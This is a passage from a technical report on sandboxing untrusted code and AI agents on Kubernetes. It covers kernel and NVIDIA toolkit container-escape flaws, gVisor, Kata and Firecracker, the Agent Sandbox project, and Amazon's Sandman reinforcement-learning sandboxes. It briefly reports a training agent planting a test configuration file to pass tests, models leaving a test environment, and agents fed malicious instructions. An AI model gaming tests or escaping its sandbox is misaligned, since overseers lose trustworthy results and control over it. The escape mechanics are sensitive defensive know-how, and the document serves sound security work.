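In its first update, Docker (2026) used seccomp to block the socket and an older system call that could also open it. Seccomp can't see which kind of socket a program requests through the older call, so Docker had to block the call entirely, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connections. The second update restored the call and blocked the socket with AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux access-control systems that act when the kernel creates the socket. Neither update automatically protected most Kubernetes nodes, which use containerd or CRI-O instead of Docker Engine.

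The evidence on user namespaces is mixed. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes how an administrator for the GNOME software project ran the exploit in a container whose root user was an ordinary user on the host. The exploit gained root inside the container but no special rights outside it. The administrator first concluded that such flaws could not escape a pod with a user namespace, but added a correction the next day, noting that an attacker could still change a cached program that another container would run. If that container were kube-proxy, the changed program would run with kube-proxy's privileges, whatever restrictions applied to the attacker's pod.

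### Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Dirty Frag

Copy Fail was at least the third widely known flaw of this kind in ten years. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) came from an error in how the kernel makes private copies of memory, and attackers had to win a race against the kernel to exploit it. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) came from an error in pipes, which pass data between programs, and required no race. *copy.fail* reports that Replit, a software company, saw changes made through Dirty Pipe appear in every container on a host, even though it used unprivileged containers and other hardening. Developers fixed each bug, but containers on a host still share one page cache.

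On 7 May 2026, eight days after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag. Like Copy Fail, it changes cached files, but it combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, so administrators who had blocked the encryption socket were still exposed. Edera's *Dirty Frag* lists Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora as affected. When Hartmann described the attack in *Dirty Frag*, no distribution had released an updated package.

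One of the two flaws can require the attacker to create a new user namespace. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) recommends disabling the affected modules and gives a setting that prevents anyone, including root, from creating user namespaces. With that setting, the node could no longer start pods with `hostUsers: false`, so it would lose the protection that option provides. The setting would not have been enough on its own, because Qualys' *Dirty Frag* explains that the second flaw needs no user namespace.

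A related flaw called Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) followed within a week. According to Google Cloud, it affected Ubuntu nodes in Google's Kubernetes service but not nodes running Google's Container-Optimized OS. Amazon Linux was also unaffected because it doesn't include the faulty module. A smaller kernel exposes a node to fewer flaws, including ones nobody has found yet, whereas blocking one type of socket mostly protects against flaws reachable through that socket.

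### Whether a container is a security boundary

Large cloud providers don't rely on containers to separate their customers. AWS states in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary". Google Cloud says containers don't provide a robust one. Im advises using virtual machines or gVisor, a kernel that runs in user space, where tenants need hard isolation.

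Other software that containers share can fail too. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (June 2026) listed five flaws in containerd, the runtime on many Kubernetes nodes. One could let an attacker tamper with the node's stored images and run code in other pods. The Kubernetes project says that running the node's components as an ordinary user would limit the damage from another of the five, but that user namespaces do not fix kernel flaws.

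Defenders of hardened containers reply that most attacks don't need a new kernel flaw. The Hugging Face attacker used a privileged pod, which Baseline would have refused, and seccomp and dropped capabilities protected Autopilot clusters from CVE-2026-23111. An administrator can enable these protections with a few lines of configuration. It makes sense to stop the easy attacks first, even if another layer of isolation is available.

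The argument that hardening also contains kernel flaws is weaker. Sidero Labs, which makes Talos, wrote in *Exploit Fail* that Copy Fail "barely scratches" its system, but conceded that the kernel was affected. Talos has a read-only file system and no shell or Python interpreter, but an attacker can bring any program in a container image. Talos's security advisory, which appears as GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), says that anyone able to schedule a pod could gain root on the node.

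Patching closes known flaws, but a node is exposed until the patch arrives and someone restarts it. AWS said SageMaker notebooks restarted after 15 May would get a kernel with the Copy Fail fix, and those restarted after 20 May would get one with the Dirty Frag fix. Even a notebook restarted promptly each time would have had at least one of these published flaws for three weeks, from 29 April to 20 May. Nodes running training jobs are harder to patch because a restart interrupts work that may have been running for weeks. AWS left customers of HyperPod, its service for large training clusters, to install the update themselves.

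AI-assisted discovery could make these gaps more frequent. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail after about an hour of scanning the kernel's encryption code, where the flaw had gone unnoticed for almost nine years. The same scan found other serious flaws that were still private when Theori published this one. Attackers can use similar tools. They can also study fixes as developers publish them, and the fix for Copy Fail was public four weeks before Theori announced the flaw.

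Suppose each new flaw leaves a node exposed for 14 days. One flaw every three years would expose the node about 1.3% of the time, close to the 1% chance of crossing the boundary assumed earlier for the agent sandbox and the model server. Four flaws a year would expose it about 15% of the time. If the two workloads shared a node, the server's expected annual loss from the sandbox would then rise from $250,000 to about $3.8 million. The loss could be higher still, because this estimate assumes that attacks come at random times, and an attacker who can run code in the sandbox at any time could wait for the next flaw.

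Defenders can use the same tools to find old flaws first, as Theori did, and kernels may eventually have fewer left. Until then, frequent discoveries weaken the case for relying on patches. The Restricted level is still worth applying to every tenant pod that can run under it. It may be enough between colleagues who could tolerate a rare escape, but not when strangers' code would share a kernel with model weights that the company can't risk losing.

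## Running untrusted code behind its own kernel

A sandboxed runtime gives untrusted code a separate kernel, so a bug like Copy Fail exposes that kernel instead of the node's. Google's gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, while Kata Containers and Firecracker use small virtual machines. Both approaches sacrifice some speed, memory or compatibility, and a team at Amazon that ran millions of sandboxes for AI training chose neither.

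### One system call through three designs

Suppose an AI agent has written a Python script that reads a data file. To get the file's contents, Python makes a system call named `read`.

In an ordinary container, a script's call to read a file goes straight to the node's kernel. The kernel checks the call against the pod's seccomp filter, if there is one, looks for the file's contents in the page cache and copies them to the script. Because the script chooses the call's arguments, a malicious script can choose ones that exploit a bug in the node's kernel.

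**gVisor** intercepts the call and hands it to a program called the Sentry. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry has its own version of every system call it supports and never passes the script's call through to the node. A second program, the Gofer, manages the container's files and gives the Sentry an open file. The Sentry then makes its own `read` call to the node's kernel and returns the result to the script. In its strictest configuration, the Sentry can't open files or create network sockets on the node. An attacker therefore needs one flaw in the Sentry and another in the node's kernel, which must be reachable through the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

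In a **virtual machine**, the call goes to a guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel with its own page cache. If the file isn't in that cache, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the node, imitates the disk and reads the data through the node's kernel. Kata Containers starts one virtual machine per pod and can use several monitors. Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon built for short-lived cloud functions. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system for running agents that uses Firecracker, partly because Firecracker imitates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

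| Design | Kernel that handles the script's call | What an attacker must break | What remains exposed on the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's | One bug in a permitted system call | Most system calls and the shared page cache |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the node's kernel | A short list of system calls, the Gofer and a virtual network device |
| Virtual machine | A guest Linux kernel | The guest kernel, then the monitor or the node's virtualisation code | The monitor, its imitated devices and the virtualisation code |

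The guest kernel is often a weak barrier, so most of the protection comes from the monitor. The guest kernel has the same bugs as any other Linux kernel of its version, and code already running as root in the guest can send malformed requests to the virtual devices without exploiting the kernel. By contrast, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry is still in a process that can make few calls to the node.

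*Tracekit Box* calls Firecracker the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer, because code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. They have an interest in the comparison, but the argument is sound, and it favours virtual machine monitors that emulate few devices. Virtual machines have a clearer advantage in compatibility, because a guest kernel runs nearly anything, while gVisor implements only widely used Linux features and some programs fail in it.

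### Selecting a runtime and requiring it

An administrator installs the runtime on some nodes and creates a RuntimeClass that refers to it:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
```

A pod selects gVisor with the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. The kubelet passes the handler's name to containerd, which starts the pod with gVisor's `runsc` instead of `runc`, the program that starts ordinary containers. To use Kata, the pod names a different class, such as `kata-qemu` in Kubernetes' example.

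*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares what the large cloud providers offer. Google's managed Kubernetes service includes gVisor, and Microsoft's includes Kata on nodes that run Azure Linux. Amazon's has no managed sandboxed runtime, so customers who want one must install and patch it themselves. Kata needs either physical servers or nested virtualisation, which lets a cloud machine run its own virtual machines. Many machine types don't support nested virtualisation.

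Admission control can reject pods that don't name the sandboxed runtime, using a short policy that runs inside the API server:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-gvisor
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
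  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'
```

A separate binding object applies the policy to chosen namespaces. The policy checks only the name of the class, so someone who could replace the `gvisor` RuntimeClass could point it at the ordinary runtime, and every pod would still pass. RuntimeClasses belong to the whole cluster, so tenants shouldn't have write access to them.

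### The Agent Sandbox project

An agent's workspace doesn't fit the usual Kubernetes objects well. It is a single pod that has to keep its files and network name, and it may sit idle for hours between tasks. According to Kubernetes (2026), a team could assemble one from a StatefulSet, a Service and a storage volume, but doing this for every agent becomes unmanageable. The project's Agent Sandbox extension adds an object for such workspaces, called a Sandbox. Its controller creates the pod, gives it a stable hostname and persistent storage, and can pause and resume it.

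Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes the Sandbox extension as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to the runtime the pod selects, so a Sandbox does not isolate anything by itself. The first example in the documentation specifies no RuntimeClass, so on most clusters it would create an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel.

Starting a new pod takes about a second, which is a noticeable delay when a person is waiting for an agent to answer. Three further objects avoid the delay:

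1. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate, which sets the image, runtime and network rules.
2. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from that template running and unused.
3. An agent's software creates a SandboxClaim when it needs somewhere to run code.
4. The controller assigns a waiting sandbox to the claim and refills the pool.

This arrangement can also improve security. In Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, administrators own the template and users create only claims. If a tenant's role permits claims but not Sandboxes or pods, the tenant can't choose a weaker runtime. The project's hardened template uses gVisor and allows outbound traffic only to DNS. Code can still leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up if the DNS server forwards queries to the internet.

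The project also supplies an admission policy, given in Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, that rejects any Sandbox without gVisor. The policy forbids service account tokens, privileged containers and mounts of the node's disk, and it checks the containers that run during start-up, where an attacker might hide a privileged one. It covers Sandbox objects, not ordinary pods, so a cluster where tenants can create pods directly also needs a rule like the one above.

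Agent Sandbox is no longer experimental. The installation guide uses release 1.0.2, and Amazon's engineers tested release 1.0.8 in October 2026. The Sandbox object's API is at `v1beta1`, so it may still change, and some of the project's own examples use the older `v1alpha1`. Google sells a managed version, and Google Cloud reported that the number of sandboxes on its Kubernetes service grew more than sixteenfold in under five months after the preview in November 2025.

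### Sandman's three million sandboxes

Reinforcement learning needs many more sandboxes. A model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. For a programming task, each attempt needs a sandbox with the right code and tools, where the model edits files and runs commands. A second sandbox then runs tests on the result to determine the reward.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built at Amazon for this work on a shared Kubernetes cluster. The service creates one pod per sandbox from an unmodified task image and mounts a small program in the pod to run the model's commands. It limits how fast it creates pods, checks that each pod works, and deletes the pod even if the training job that requested it has abandoned it.

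From 3 to 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, which used up to 432 GPUs at once. A later production run reached 11,858 sandboxes at the same time, though these were very small. Demand was uneven, with one group of runs creating 1.8 sandboxes a second on average but 132 in its busiest second.

Yan and colleagues also compared Sandman with three open-source systems by requesting 10,000 sandboxes at once. They counted a sandbox as usable when its first command succeeded.

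| System | Usable sandboxes | Time until half were usable | Time until all were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman | 10,000 | 116 s | 308 s |
| Agent Sandbox, default client | 1,124 | – | – |
| Agent Sandbox with pacing, retries and spreading | 10,000 | 198 s | 547 s |
| OpenSandbox with pacing | 5,552 | – | – |
| CubeSandbox, which uses virtual machines | 7,740 | – | – |

The comparison favours Sandman, which its developers had tuned more than the others. In repeated runs with different settings, Sandman took 237–282 seconds to deliver all 10,000 sandboxes, and Agent Sandbox took 259–301. Agent Sandbox was faster at creating sandboxes one by one, at 1.45 seconds against Sandman's 2.18. More importantly, a burst of unpaced requests can fail even when the cluster has enough machines.

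Failures in production came mostly from services that all the cluster's users shared. In three of the four groups of runs, between 91.2% and 99.7% of attempts avoided a sandbox failure. In the fourth, only 69.5% of attempts got a pod, but 12 of its 39 runs hit outages and retried repeatedly. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts got a pod. In one group, Yan and colleagues attribute 99.5% of failures to admission webhooks that the API server couldn't reach. Clusters often enforce security rules through webhooks, so a burst of sandboxes can disable the service that checks them. A policy that runs inside the API server, like the gVisor requirement above, avoids this dependency.

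In an earlier version, cancelled requests also created pods that nobody was waiting for. In a stress test, at least 4,181 of these surplus pods were running near the end of the job. The current version left none behind in the 10,000-sandbox test.

### Sandman's choice of a shared kernel

Sandman runs model-written code as root in ordinary containers that share kernels with other pods. The containers are not privileged and have no service account token, but they also lack a seccomp filter, user namespace and read-only file system. Yan and colleagues treat the model's code as untrusted and say they do not claim to protect against a malicious tenant on the same node.

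Sandman's developers give two reasons for not using a separate kernel. Virtual machines would need physical servers or nested virtualisation, and gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman installs in each pod to block outbound traffic. They also have not measured gVisor's overhead.

The hardware reason is valid, but it doesn't apply to all of Yan and colleagues' machines. They ran CubeSandbox's virtual machines with nested virtualisation on 42 nodes for the comparison, and the training cluster already includes machines of the same family. CubeSandbox failed on at least 9% of requests in every burst, though Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have set it up poorly. They also note that the Chinese company Moonshot used Firecracker virtual machines when training its Kimi K3 model, so virtual machines can work for this purpose.

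The packet-filter problem seems easier to solve. Sandman filters traffic inside each pod because its service account can't create network policies. A network plugin that enforced those policies outside the pod would not depend on gVisor's packet filter. Google's managed Agent Sandbox already combines gVisor with default-deny networking. The team that runs Sandman also runs the cluster's network, so it could presumably give the service account the permission it lacks.

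Neither reason explains why the seccomp filter and user namespace are missing. Both protections add almost no overhead, and task images could still run as root inside a user namespace.

Sandman's sandboxes don't run code from paying strangers, which lowers the risk. But the models are under pressure to earn rewards any way they can, and one earlier agent planted a test configuration file to get past the tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that containing the misbehaviour of increasingly capable agents is one of the main bottlenecks in the company's sandbox service. The attack on Hugging Face also began with models that had left a test environment.

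Even a tiny risk of escape matters with this many sandboxes. If code escaped from one sandbox in a million, running 3.13 million sandboxes over two weeks would lead to about three escapes. Each would give the attacker root on a node and access to the other pods there.

A shared kernel could be reasonable on nodes that run only one team's sandboxes and hold nothing valuable. An escape there might corrupt some rewards and force the team to rebuild a node. But Sandman's nodes also run other workloads, and at one point its jobs were restricted to 115 nodes that were already full of other jobs' pods. Moving the sandboxes to dedicated nodes would remove much of the risk without changing the runtime.

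### What a separate kernel costs

Published start-up times differ partly because they measure different things. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* gives less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for a Kata virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, excluding the time Kubernetes takes to schedule a pod and connect its network. In Yan and colleagues' tests, CubeSandbox restored a saved virtual machine in 80 milliseconds, but about a fifth of the restored machines were not yet ready for their first command. A warm pool hides these delays, but the waiting sandboxes occupy memory.

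Programs that make many system calls slow down the most. In *Secure Kubernetes Workload Deployment with Automated Enforcement of Cluster-Defined Policies*, Rossi, Facchinetti and colleagues ran common server programs in ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata on one 12-core machine. The latency figures below are 99th-percentile values, meaning 99% of requests finished within that time.

| Test | gVisor | Kata |
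|---|---|---|
| Latency of the Nginx web server | 10.9 times as long | 17.7 times as long |
| Latency of the Lighttpd web server | 5.4 times as long | 4.7 times as long |
| Requests per second, both web servers | At least 70.6% fewer | At least 70.6% fewer |
| Queries per second, MongoDB and Redis databases | At most 43.8% fewer | At most 43.8% fewer |

The web servers did little except return the same small page, so almost all their work was system calls. A program that mostly calculates would slow down much less. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare company, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Each call to the agents' language model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

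The same is partly true of reinforcement learning. Sandman's sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action. Running the tests took 8–11% of training time with one set of tests per attempt, and 38% in a group of runs that used up to two sets. If a sandboxed runtime made tests take 50% longer, training would slow by roughly 4–6% in the first case and 19% in the second, assuming nothing else changed.

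For memory, Google Cloud reserves a fixed 130 MiB and a quarter of a processor for each Kata pod. At one point, Sandman's training runs had up to 1,728 attempts in progress, each with its own sandbox. If every sandbox were a Kata pod, the extra memory would be:

1,728 × 130 MiB = 224,640 MiB ≈ 219 GiB

The 1,728 sandboxes normally requested 8 GiB each, or 13,824 GiB in total, so this is an increase of 1.6%. One of Sandman's node types fits 21 such sandboxes. If the overhead reduced that to 20, the sandboxes would need 87 nodes instead of 83. At the list prices that Yan and colleagues use, four more nodes cost about $19 an hour, while the 432 GPUs in use at the time cost about $8,700. The extra processor time, equivalent to 432 processors, would fit in those nodes' idle capacity. This estimate excludes grading sandboxes and holds only if nodes of that size and price support nested virtualisation.

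Kata's overhead matters more for small sandboxes. The 11,858 sandboxes in Sandman's largest run requested only 128 MiB each, so Kata would have doubled their memory, adding about 1.5 TiB in total. DeepSeek's service runs more than 2,500 containers on one physical machine. At Google's rates, the overhead for that many Kata pods would reserve about 317 GiB of memory and 625 processors, more than most servers have. Google Cloud gives no fixed figure for gVisor but describes its base memory use as low, so gVisor is probably the better choice for packing many small sandboxes onto a node.

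Rossi and colleagues argue that programs an organisation has checked, and that handle no untrusted data, do not need a sandbox if they run on separate nodes. Engineers disagree about which agents need one. In a panel discussion reported in April 2026 by Superuser, a publication of the OpenInfra open-source community, Janet Kuo of Google said that agents that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers, while those that run generated code need strict sandboxing. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA would sandbox everything that isn't completely trusted, because even a summariser can receive malicious instructions in the text it reads. Kuo's distinction holds only if the summariser has no tools, so an administrator should check what an agent can do before running it in a standard container.

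### What a separate kernel does not stop

A sandboxed runtime limits what code can do to the node's kernel. It does not control which systems the code may contact over the network or what it may do with credentials it finds. Podala Narasimha therefore places the runtime among seven layers of defence and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. In one example, the agent writes a script that looks for a service account token and then attacks the kernel. Each of four layers blocks part of the attack:

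- The pod has no token to steal.
- gVisor or Kata keeps the script away from the node's kernel.
- The network policy allows no outbound traffic, so the script can't download more tools or send data out.
- Tetragon, a program that monitors the node's kernel, stops any process that opens the token's usual location.

The design is plausible, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of it. The Tetragon rule may also fail with a sandboxed runtime, because the script's file requests go to the Sentry or the guest kernel, while Tetragon monitors the node's kernel. That matters little if the pod has no token, but administrators shouldn't count on host monitoring to detect activity inside a sandbox.

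**Allowed network access** leaves the largest gap. A script allowed to contact a code repository can send stolen files there, whichever runtime it uses. The instance metadata service is a particular danger. On Google's service, pods in gVisor can't reach the node's metadata, but pods in Kata can unless a network policy blocks them. The Agent Sandbox admission policy suggests that keeping a pod off the node's own network effectively blocks the metadata service. This isn't always true, because Sandman's pods could obtain session tokens from the service when they ran without the traffic filter.

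Network controls can also fail without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues found six test pods labeled as having outbound traffic blocked, but all six could reach the internet because nothing had installed the filter. In an earlier version of Sandman, an unrelated pod could run commands in other sandboxes through a connection that required no password. Neither problem involved a kernel flaw, so neither gVisor nor Kata would have prevented them.

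Stolen credentials work just as well from inside a sandbox. Maiti found 12 API keys in a single agent's shell settings, where any process on the machine could read them. His remedy is a proxy that runs in a second container beside the agent, holds the keys and adds them to approved requests. An attacker can still misuse the proxy while controlling the agent, but can't simply copy the keys.

gVisor and Kata give a kernel to each pod, not to each container, so a proxy in the agent's pod shares the agent's kernel. With Kata, a flaw like Copy Fail in the guest kernel could let the agent's code take over the proxy without escaping the virtual machine. Running the proxy in a separate pod gives it a different kernel but makes requests slightly slower.

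**Flaws in the isolating software** can still let an attacker escape. The virtual machine monitor and the Sentry have bugs of their own, so administrators have to patch them as promptly as the node's kernel. Storage drivers run outside the sandbox, often with high privileges. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who exploits one could compromise the entire node.

Shared hardware can also leak data, because some processor flaws let one program infer another's data when both use the same core. According to the gVisor project, gVisor can do little to prevent this. Google's service reduces the risk by using a Linux feature to control which programs may share a core, and it turns off core sharing by default on Intel machines. The node's administrator can still read a sandbox's memory unless the sandbox is an encrypted virtual machine.

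## Giving containers access to GPUs and fast interconnects

The agent sandboxes described so far ran on CPUs, but training jobs and model servers need GPUs. The GPU driver normally runs in the node's kernel, and some of the software that connects a container to the driver runs as root.

### From the node's driver to the container

On a node with NVIDIA GPUs, three pieces of software give a container access to a GPU. Administrators often install this software with the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's add-on for managing GPU nodes.

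The **driver** is a set of kernel modules that programs reach through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`. In *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, Edera, a company that sells an isolation product, traces what happens when a program uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. A request for GPU memory, for example, reaches the driver as an `ioctl`, a system call that carries device-specific commands. Default seccomp filters allow `ioctl` because many ordinary programs need it, so malicious code in a GPU container can send the driver a wide range of commands.

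Edera also objects that the driver is closed source, but this is out of date for newer hardware. Yucesoy and Satzger (2025), in *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source*, report that NVIDIA's B200 GPUs work only with the open version of the driver. Outsiders can inspect that code, but a flaw in it could still give an attacker control of the node's kernel.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the GPU device files and driver libraries to a container as it starts. The device plugin reports to the kubelet which GPUs the node has and whether they are healthy, and the kubelet tracks which are free. A pod requests one GPU with the line `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`.

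| Part | Privileges on the node | What a tenant can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Full control, as part of the kernel | The commands it receives |
| Container Toolkit | Root | The container image it prepares |
| Device plugin, or its replacement | A system pod with access to the node's devices, often as root | The device request and its settings |
| Program in the container | Only what the pod's restrictions allow | Everything |

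### The status of Dynamic Resource Allocation

A device plugin can only count GPUs. Kubernetes' *DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs Overview* explains that a pod gets a whole unit or nothing, and can't ask for a particular configuration or for GPUs with a fast connection between them. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) replaces the plugin with claims that describe the device a pod needs:

```yaml
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
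kind: ResourceClaimTemplate
metadata:
  name: one-gpu
spec:
  spec:
    devices:
      requests:
      - name: gpu
        exactly:
          deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com
```

Kubernetes describes how a claim becomes a device in a container:

1. The DRA driver on each node publishes a list of its devices.
2. A tenant submits a pod with a claim, and an admission webhook checks the claim's settings.
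3. The scheduler chooses a node and a matching device.
4. The kubelet asks the node's DRA driver to prepare the device. The driver writes a file in a format called the Container Device Interface (CDI), which lists what to add to the container.
5. The container runtime reads the file and makes the additions.

The core of DRA became stable in v1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). In v1.37, the current release, DRA can also serve old-style requests such as `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`, so existing pod files keep working. Administrators can taint a single GPU, which keeps new pods off it and can evict the pods already using it. Kubernetes lists this feature as newly stable too. However, a check that stops the scheduler from combining incompatible partitions of one GPU is still in alpha and off by default.

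DRA assigns devices more precisely but adds no isolation between tenants, because their containers still call the same driver. An existing admission policy or quota that covers only `nvidia.com/gpu` may not apply to a pod that gets its GPU through a claim, so an administrator has to update those rules before allowing claims.

### NVIDIAScape

The toolkit uses hooks, programs that the container runtime runs at fixed points in a container's life. In May 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in one of these hooks to NVIDIA at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. They named it NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266).

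Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook ran as root on the node but took its environment variables from the container image. Environment variables are settings that a program reads as it starts, and some can make it load extra code. The hook also ran in the container's file tree, so an attacker could put the code in the image along with the setting that loaded it. When a node started the image, the attacker's code ran there as root.

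The pod restrictions covered earlier would probably not have stopped this. Running as a non-root user, dropping capabilities and using seccomp limit the processes inside the container, but the hook runs as a separate process on the node. An admission rule that allowed only images the organisation had checked could have stopped it.

MITRE (2025), which maintains the official vulnerability records, lists a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. Wiz's post also lists Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but this appears to be a mistake, because the post's instructions for installing the fixed toolkit are for users of older Operator versions. Anyone who could not update could disable the hook.

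Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. According to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*, it based the figure on an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. The estimate does not show how many of the vulnerable environments ran container images from untrusted sources, which put them at the greatest risk. The US agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, only one day after Wiz published.

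### Other flaws in the toolkit

NVIDIAScape was one of at least four serious flaws in the toolkit in less than two years.

| Flaw | Became public | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 1.17.4, unless an administrator enables one optional feature |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 1.17.8 |
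| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz also found the first of these. A malicious image could mount the node's whole disk read-only. That was enough to take over the node, because the disk includes the socket programs use to send commands to the container runtime, and Linux lets a program write to a socket even on a read-only mount.

Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that NVIDIA's fix still left systems open to container escapes. The bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-23359. The Hacker News (2025) notes that version 1.17.4 of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit closes it unless the administrator has enabled a feature that takes CUDA compatibility libraries from the container.

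The 2026 flaw is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a preliminary score of 8.5 and offers no workaround, so administrators need to update. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected too.

Changing the toolkit's mode is not a dependable defence. The first flaw did not affect containers that received their GPUs through CDI, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected only installations that used CDI. An administrator who switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw could have become exposed to NVIDIAScape.

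Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier besides the container, such as a virtual machine. For the company with four workloads, an attacker is more likely to get in through the fine-tuning job, because it depends on openly available software. An attacker could use a malicious image in that job to take over its node, but not the separate nodes that hold the model weights.

### Forwarding driver calls or moving the driver

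gVisor leaves the driver in the node's kernel and limits the commands that reach it. Kata with GPU passthrough moves the driver into a virtual machine.

gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component of the Sentry called nvproxy. When a program sends a command to the GPU, nvproxy copies the command's parameters into the Sentry's memory, translates any that refer to the program's own memory or open files, and sends the command to the node's driver. A seccomp filter on the Sentry permits only the commands that nvproxy supports. gVisor's developers compiled that list by running many GPU programs and recording what they needed. Because nvproxy does little processing, they expect negligible slowdown for programs that spend most of their time on the GPU.

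This arrangement keeps gVisor's protection for the rest of the kernel. But an attacker inside the sandbox can exploit a driver flaw in a command that nvproxy forwards. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that a GPU reads and writes directly.

A node that uses gVisor may still depend on the toolkit. Google's service has its own software for adding GPUs to containers, but gVisor's instructions for other systems include a setup with NVIDIA's container runtime. In that setup, a malicious image might still reach a vulnerable hook.

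With passthrough, the node's kernel never loads NVIDIA's driver for the assigned GPU. Kata Containers documents NVIDIA's reference design, which works in five steps:

1. Software on the node attaches the GPU to VFIO, a Linux framework for handing devices to virtual machines.
2. A device plugin advertises the GPU as `nvidia.com/pgpu`, and the tenant's pod requests it along with a Kata RuntimeClass.
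3. Kata asks the kubelet which GPU it has assigned to the pod, then starts a virtual machine with that GPU attached.
4. The guest kernel loads its own copy of NVIDIA's driver.
5. An agent inside the virtual machine adds the GPU to the container.

The GPU can read and write memory without going through the processor, so its memory access must also be limited. Red Hat explains that a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts the GPU to the memory of the virtual machine it is assigned to.

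| Route | Where the driver runs | What a driver flaw exposes | What a toolkit flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's kernel | The node | The node |
| gVisor | The node's kernel | The node, if nvproxy forwards the faulty command | Possibly the node |
| Kata with passthrough | The guest kernel | The virtual machine | The virtual machine |

Passthrough protects better against flaws in NVIDIA's software, since an attacker who exploited one would still have to escape from the virtual machine. It also gives the tenant more direct control of the hardware, so the operator has to reset the GPU and make sure its firmware is unchanged before another tenant uses it.

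### Whether gVisor is practical for GPU work

Landon Clipp, an engineer who built a service for running customers' GPU containers, rejected gVisor for two reasons given in KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026). Google has to update gVisor whenever NVIDIA changes the format of driver commands, which can happen in any release, and gVisor supports only a handful of GPU models.

gVisor's own documentation confirms both limits. Each release of gVisor works only with an exact list of driver versions. An operator can make it run with an unlisted version, but its developers won't support that. An urgent security fix for the driver could therefore force an operator to wait for gVisor to catch up.

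Google Cloud nevertheless supports GPUs in gVisor, and its documentation lists inference and training among the uses. The short list of supported GPUs includes many that AI companies use, such as the A100 and H100. Support for the newer H200, B200 and GB200 is in preview. Google's virtual-machine sandboxes don't support GPUs, so gVisor is its only managed sandbox that does.

The disagreement comes largely from who controls the software. Google chooses the node's operating system, driver and gVisor version together, so its customers rarely have to match them. An operator with its own machines has to match them itself, and its customers may need a driver that gVisor does not support. Gardener, open-source software for managing clusters, has a setting for GPUs in gVisor that works with NVIDIA's device plugin, but gVisor's documentation still warns that Kubernetes environments other than Google's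 might not work.

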